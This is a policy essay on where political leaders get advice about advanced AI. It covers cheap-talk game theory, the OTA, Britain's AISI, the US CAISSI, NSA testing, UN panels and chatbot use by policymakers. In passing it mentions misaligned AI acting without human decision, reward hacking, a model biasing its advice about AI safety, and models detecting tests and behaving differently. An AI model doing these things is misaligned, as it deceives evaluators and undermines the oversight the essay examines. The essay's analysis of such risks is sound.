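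Leaders may draw the wrong lesson from nuclear history. Governments could rely on deterrence because a bomb does nothing until a person decides to use it, and Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a test. A misaligned AI might act without anyone's decision, and other countries might not detect its training. Churchill fully grasped the atomic bomb only when he read about a successful desert test, which at the time harmed few people compared with what came later. A leader who waits for equally convincing proof about superintelligence may get it only when the system is out of control. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may give some warning first.

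## Where leaders get technical advice

Reagan backed cuts in CFCs without understanding the chemistry himself, because people he trusted understood it. Presidents and prime ministers constantly rely on central bankers for advice on interest rates and on doctors for advice on vaccines, and voters would worry about a leader who insisted on working these things out alone. Leaders could rely on advisers for superintelligence too. A president who knows nothing about neural networks but has excellent advisers may well make better decisions than one who has read a few books on AI.

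AI changes every month, and no head of government has time to follow it, but a government can understand the technology even if its leader doesn't. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published when it founded its testing institute, argued that governments could make effective policy only "if they understand the technology better than they do today".

Delegating technical questions to advisers works only if the advisers can find out what is happening inside AI companies and report it honestly. The leader also has to know whom to believe when advisers disagree.

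### What an adviser with a stake can say

Much of the advice leaders get about AI comes from people who would gain or lose by what the leaders decide. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can tell a decision-maker who can't check the advice. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk, because the adviser can say anything without penalty.

Suppose the right amount of freedom for AI companies lies somewhere on a scale from 0 (stop all development) to 1 (no limits). An adviser from an AI company knows the right point, but the leader considers every point equally likely. The leader wants to choose the right point, and the company wants slightly more freedom than that, by an amount b, called its bias. If b is 0.1 and the right point is 0.5, the company wants 0.6.

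The leader can't trust an exact figure from the company. If the leader believed its figures, the company would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If the leader knew this and subtracted 0.1, the company would say 0.7 so that the leader still arrived at 0.6.

A vague answer can still be honest. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right point is below or above 0.3, and the leader picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right point is exactly 0.3, the company wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. If the right point is lower, the company prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the company prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie in any of these cases.

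The same reasoning gives the number of different messages the adviser can send. At each boundary between two ranges, the company's preferred point must lie halfway between their middles, so the upper range must be 4b wider than the lower one. N ranges fit on a scale of length 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Company's bias | Most messages possible | Ranges the leader can learn | Leader's average error |
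|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.145 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.25 |

With a bias of 0.25, the adviser tells the leader only that the answer is somewhere on the scale, so the leader learns nothing and picks 0.5.

The ranges are narrowest where the company argues against its own interests. With a bias of 0.02, the message closest to "stop" covers 4% of the scale, while the one closest to "no limits" covers 36%. A leader therefore learns more from a company's warning about its own product than from its reassurance. For the same reason, the leader should pay most attention to a campaign group that wants a ban if it says that a model is safe.

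The leader could also let the company decide. If the company's bias is 0.1, the decision would be wrong by 0.1, less than the average error of 0.145 when the leader listens and then chooses. Wouter Dessein, another economist, showed in 2002 that handing over the decision beats asking for advice whenever the bias is small enough for the advice to be of any use. This is a serious argument for letting AI companies police themselves, as Trump's accord does. But if the bias were 0.4, the leader would do better to ignore the company and guess.

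The model assumes that the leader knows how biased the adviser is, and in which direction. With AI companies, this is often unclear. When Amodei asks for limits on AI, he may be giving a warning that goes against his own interests or, as his critics suspect, seeking rules that would hurt his competitors more than his own company. The model also assumes that the leader can't check the adviser's claims. An adviser can tell the leader much more if the adviser can prove a claim or a neutral expert can test it, so governments have good reason to employ their own experts.

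### Advice for legislatures

Congress used to have its own technology office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the office's output at about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee heads requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. By the end, the OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost $22 million a year, or $45 million in today's money.

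Congress did not always follow the OTA's advice. In 1984 a paper written for the office concluded that the near-perfect missile defence Reagan hoped for was too remote to guide national policy, but Congress kept funding the research. The OTA's balanced board gave it some protection against charges of bias, but in 1995 Newt Gingrich's Republican majority, which wanted a smaller government and lower spending, closed the office.

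Congress now relies on several partial substitutes for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing" but no replacement for the OTA. Fellowship programmes also place technologists in congressional offices, though critics say they too often have links to the industry. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

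Company briefings fill much of the gap. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it was about AI. That is slightly more than the OTA's last budget in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the office, thinks an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, but Kosar says it doesn't seem to want to, partly because voters think it already has too many staff.

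Germany kept its equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run since 1990. The office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, making Germany's parliament one of the first to have one. But the European Union writes most of the AI rules that apply in Germany, which limits how far the Bundestag could act on the study, however much its members learnt from it.

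### Government testing bodies

Parliamentary offices mostly work from what others have published. Testing bodies can examine the models themselves, sometimes before the public sees them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. The government exempts it from civil service pay limits so it can compete for talent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software.

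AISI also has unusually good access to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published the four-page letter the next day. A published letter is harder for a prime minister to ignore than a private one, but publication doesn't show that he read it closely or changed his mind.

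However, AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on early access. They want it to do more work that doesn't require access, such as researching how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. If they are right, Burnham's best source of independent advice depends on the goodwill of a foreign president and the companies it tests.

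The American testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), where "super intelligence" means AI in general. It is much weaker than Britain's AISI, although most of the leading companies are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The think tank IFP put it at $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimated that the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, includes a request to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million.

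A small budget can make the advice wrong as well as scarce. In July AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, because a model may succeed only with a lot of computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A president could therefore get a reassuring result only because the testers ran out of money.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now temporarily in charge. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* said at the end of September that none of the centre's six teams was hiring. Any government would face a version of this problem, because many of the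 people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and appointing them makes the advisory body look less independent.

In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing its test results, after reports that officials had told it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some of the centre's public work continues, since NIST is asking for comments on new draft guidance. Reporting to the White House could give the centre more influence over the president, but it could also lead staff to tone down findings that the president would dislike.

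The centre's remit is also a limitation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, although one team studies "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The centre must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries, which gives it a stake in what leaders conclude about the danger.

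Intelligence agencies have taken over part of the work. Trump's June order set up secret tests of how well AI models can hack, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in a leading role. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and companies may share more with an agency that keeps secrets. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the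 rules of the voluntary scheme were still unpublished a month after officials finished them. The NSA may be giving Trump excellent advice on AI and hacking, but most legislators can't judge it because so much is secret.

### International scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, draws on more than 100 experts and sets out what the published research does and doesn't show. It recommends no policies, so governments that disagree about what to do can all use it. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, by December 2026 models could handle tasks more than five times as long as they could when the latest edition came out in February. It also can't report what companies keep secret.

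The United Nations has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts report annually. In September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for tougher rules. In Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms*, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, had predicted that the panel and the UN forum it reports to would be "mostly powerless". She also called them by far the most globally inclusive approach to governing AI. A small country without its own testers may get more from the panel than Britain or the United States would.

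| Body | Size | Access to unreleased models | Powers | Known influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995 | About 140 staff, $22 million a year | Closed before frontier models existed | Advice only | Some 750 reports, which Congress could ignore |
| US Government Accountability Office's technology team | More than 100 staff | None known | Advice to Congress | Partly replaced the OTA |
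| German parliamentary technology office | Small research team | None known | Advice to the Bundestag | An early study of generative AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Yes, if companies agree | Can't compel companies | Finds flaws before release and writes to the prime minister |
| US testing body (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Yes, if companies agree | Can't compel companies | Unclear since it stopped publishing results |
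| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | None | Reviews evidence without recommending policy | Gives governments a shared summary |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None known | Annual reports | Warned leaders in September 2026 |

Most of the examples of influence in the last column are things these bodies produced. Decisions that a head of government changed because of one of them are much harder to find.

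### Dependence on companies

With so few independent experts, leaders often hear directly from the people who build AI. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined talks with Macron, Merz and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*.

The UN Security Council has also turned to executives. In September 2025 it heard from two academics, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and on how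 to verify what they can do.

Three officials responded to the same briefing, and each drew the conclusion that suited his government's existing policy. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies specialise in.

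In the cheap-talk model, a warning is more informative when it comes from someone who sells the product, so Miliband had some reason to take Altman's warning seriously. He could also ask AISI whether its tests supported it. Most countries on the Council have no such body and had to decide whether to take the executives' word. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had told the Council in 2023 that companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems, as Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*. He suggested developing ways to test the systems, but three years later the Council was still relying on companies to describe the danger.

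It can be hard to tell which way a company is biased. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and also makes competing models. Bessent would have needed a technical expert independent of both companies to tell him whether the concerns were justified.

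Governments also depend on companies for equipment and money. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory's staff might hesitate to tell ministers that one of those companies should withdraw a model.

Companies may also learn of a danger before any government does. For example, an AI company testing an unreleased model might find a weakness in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments secret. It could tell its own government first and withhold the method of attack from everyone else.

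That would be responsible, because it would give criminals less chance to exploit the weakness. But the company would be choosing which government heard first, and leaders of other countries couldn't protect their networks until someone told them.

If a company said it had found a weakness in an algorithm and shared the details, a government with its own mathematicians could test the claim. No agency could confirm in the same way that a company's next model would stay under human control, if the company told a president it would.

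### Advice from AI itself

Policymakers are also asking AI for advice. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported that 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, the same share as for experts and web searches, and up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. Their most common uses are background research on policy (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%).

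The survey doesn't show that these people understand AI any better. Someone can use a chatbot every day to tidy up memos without knowing how its developers trained it. The 27% also covers every policy topic and combines elected politicians with their staff.

The survey shows that AI companies now have another way of reaching policymakers, besides lobbyists and briefings. A senator who asks a chatbot whether the government should regulate AI companies is consulting a product made by one of them. Nothing in the survey suggests that the answers favour the developer, and a model trained on a huge range of writing may give a fairer summary than a lobbyist would. An aide could check for bias by asking models from several companies the same question and comparing the answers.

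One advantage of a chatbot as a tutor is that a minister can ask it very basic questions in private, as often as necessary, without looking foolish. For a leader who doesn't know what a large language model is, that could be more useful than a formal briefing. But it would be a problem if leaders asked advanced AI whether advanced AI was safe, because a misaligned model would have a stake in the answer, and nobody would know the size or direction of its bias.

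### Choosing between advisers who disagree

Even with good advisers, a leader has to choose between them when they disagree. A president could leave that choice to a chief adviser, but would then have to choose the chief adviser. A physicist who worries about loss of control would give different advice from an investor who doesn't.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed in 2001 how a novice can decide which of two experts to trust. The novice can compare their qualifications, their past records, their interests, how many other experts agree with each, and how well each answers the other's objections. Qualifications and the number of experts on each side don't help much with superintelligence, because highly qualified people disagree about it. Past records help more. A leader can compare what each adviser predicted two years ago about AI's abilities with what happened. That would show who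 has been right about the pace of progress, but not who is right about whether people could control a superintelligence, because nobody has yet tried.

Having advisers argue in front of the leader is probably the most useful method. A leader who hears from them separately gets two confident accounts. When they meet together, each has to explain why the other is wrong, and the leader can ask what evidence would settle the disagreement. Truman's three advisers gave him a single recommendation in seven minutes, so he never heard the case for a test ban.

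The leader also needs to know which disagreements would change the decision. In the earlier example, a leader had reason to slow down whether the risk of catastrophe was 5% or 50%. A leader can often find this out without technical knowledge by asking each adviser, "Would you recommend something different if the other adviser were right about the risk?"

Part of the decision is political. Technical advisers can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept for the sake of cheaper medicine or a lead over China. IST's respondents, who complained about senior officials' lack of expertise, disagreed greatly about how much risk to accept. A leader who leaves that question to technical advisers lets them make a political choice, perhaps without either side noticing.

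Leaders can rely on advisers for most technical knowledge, but not all of it. Suppose one adviser tells a prime minister that a new model passed every safety test, and another says that the model probably recognised the tests. A prime minister who thinks of AI as ordinary software will treat the second point as minor, while one who knows that developers train models, and that models can behave differently when they detect a test, will ask the first adviser how anyone ruled that out.
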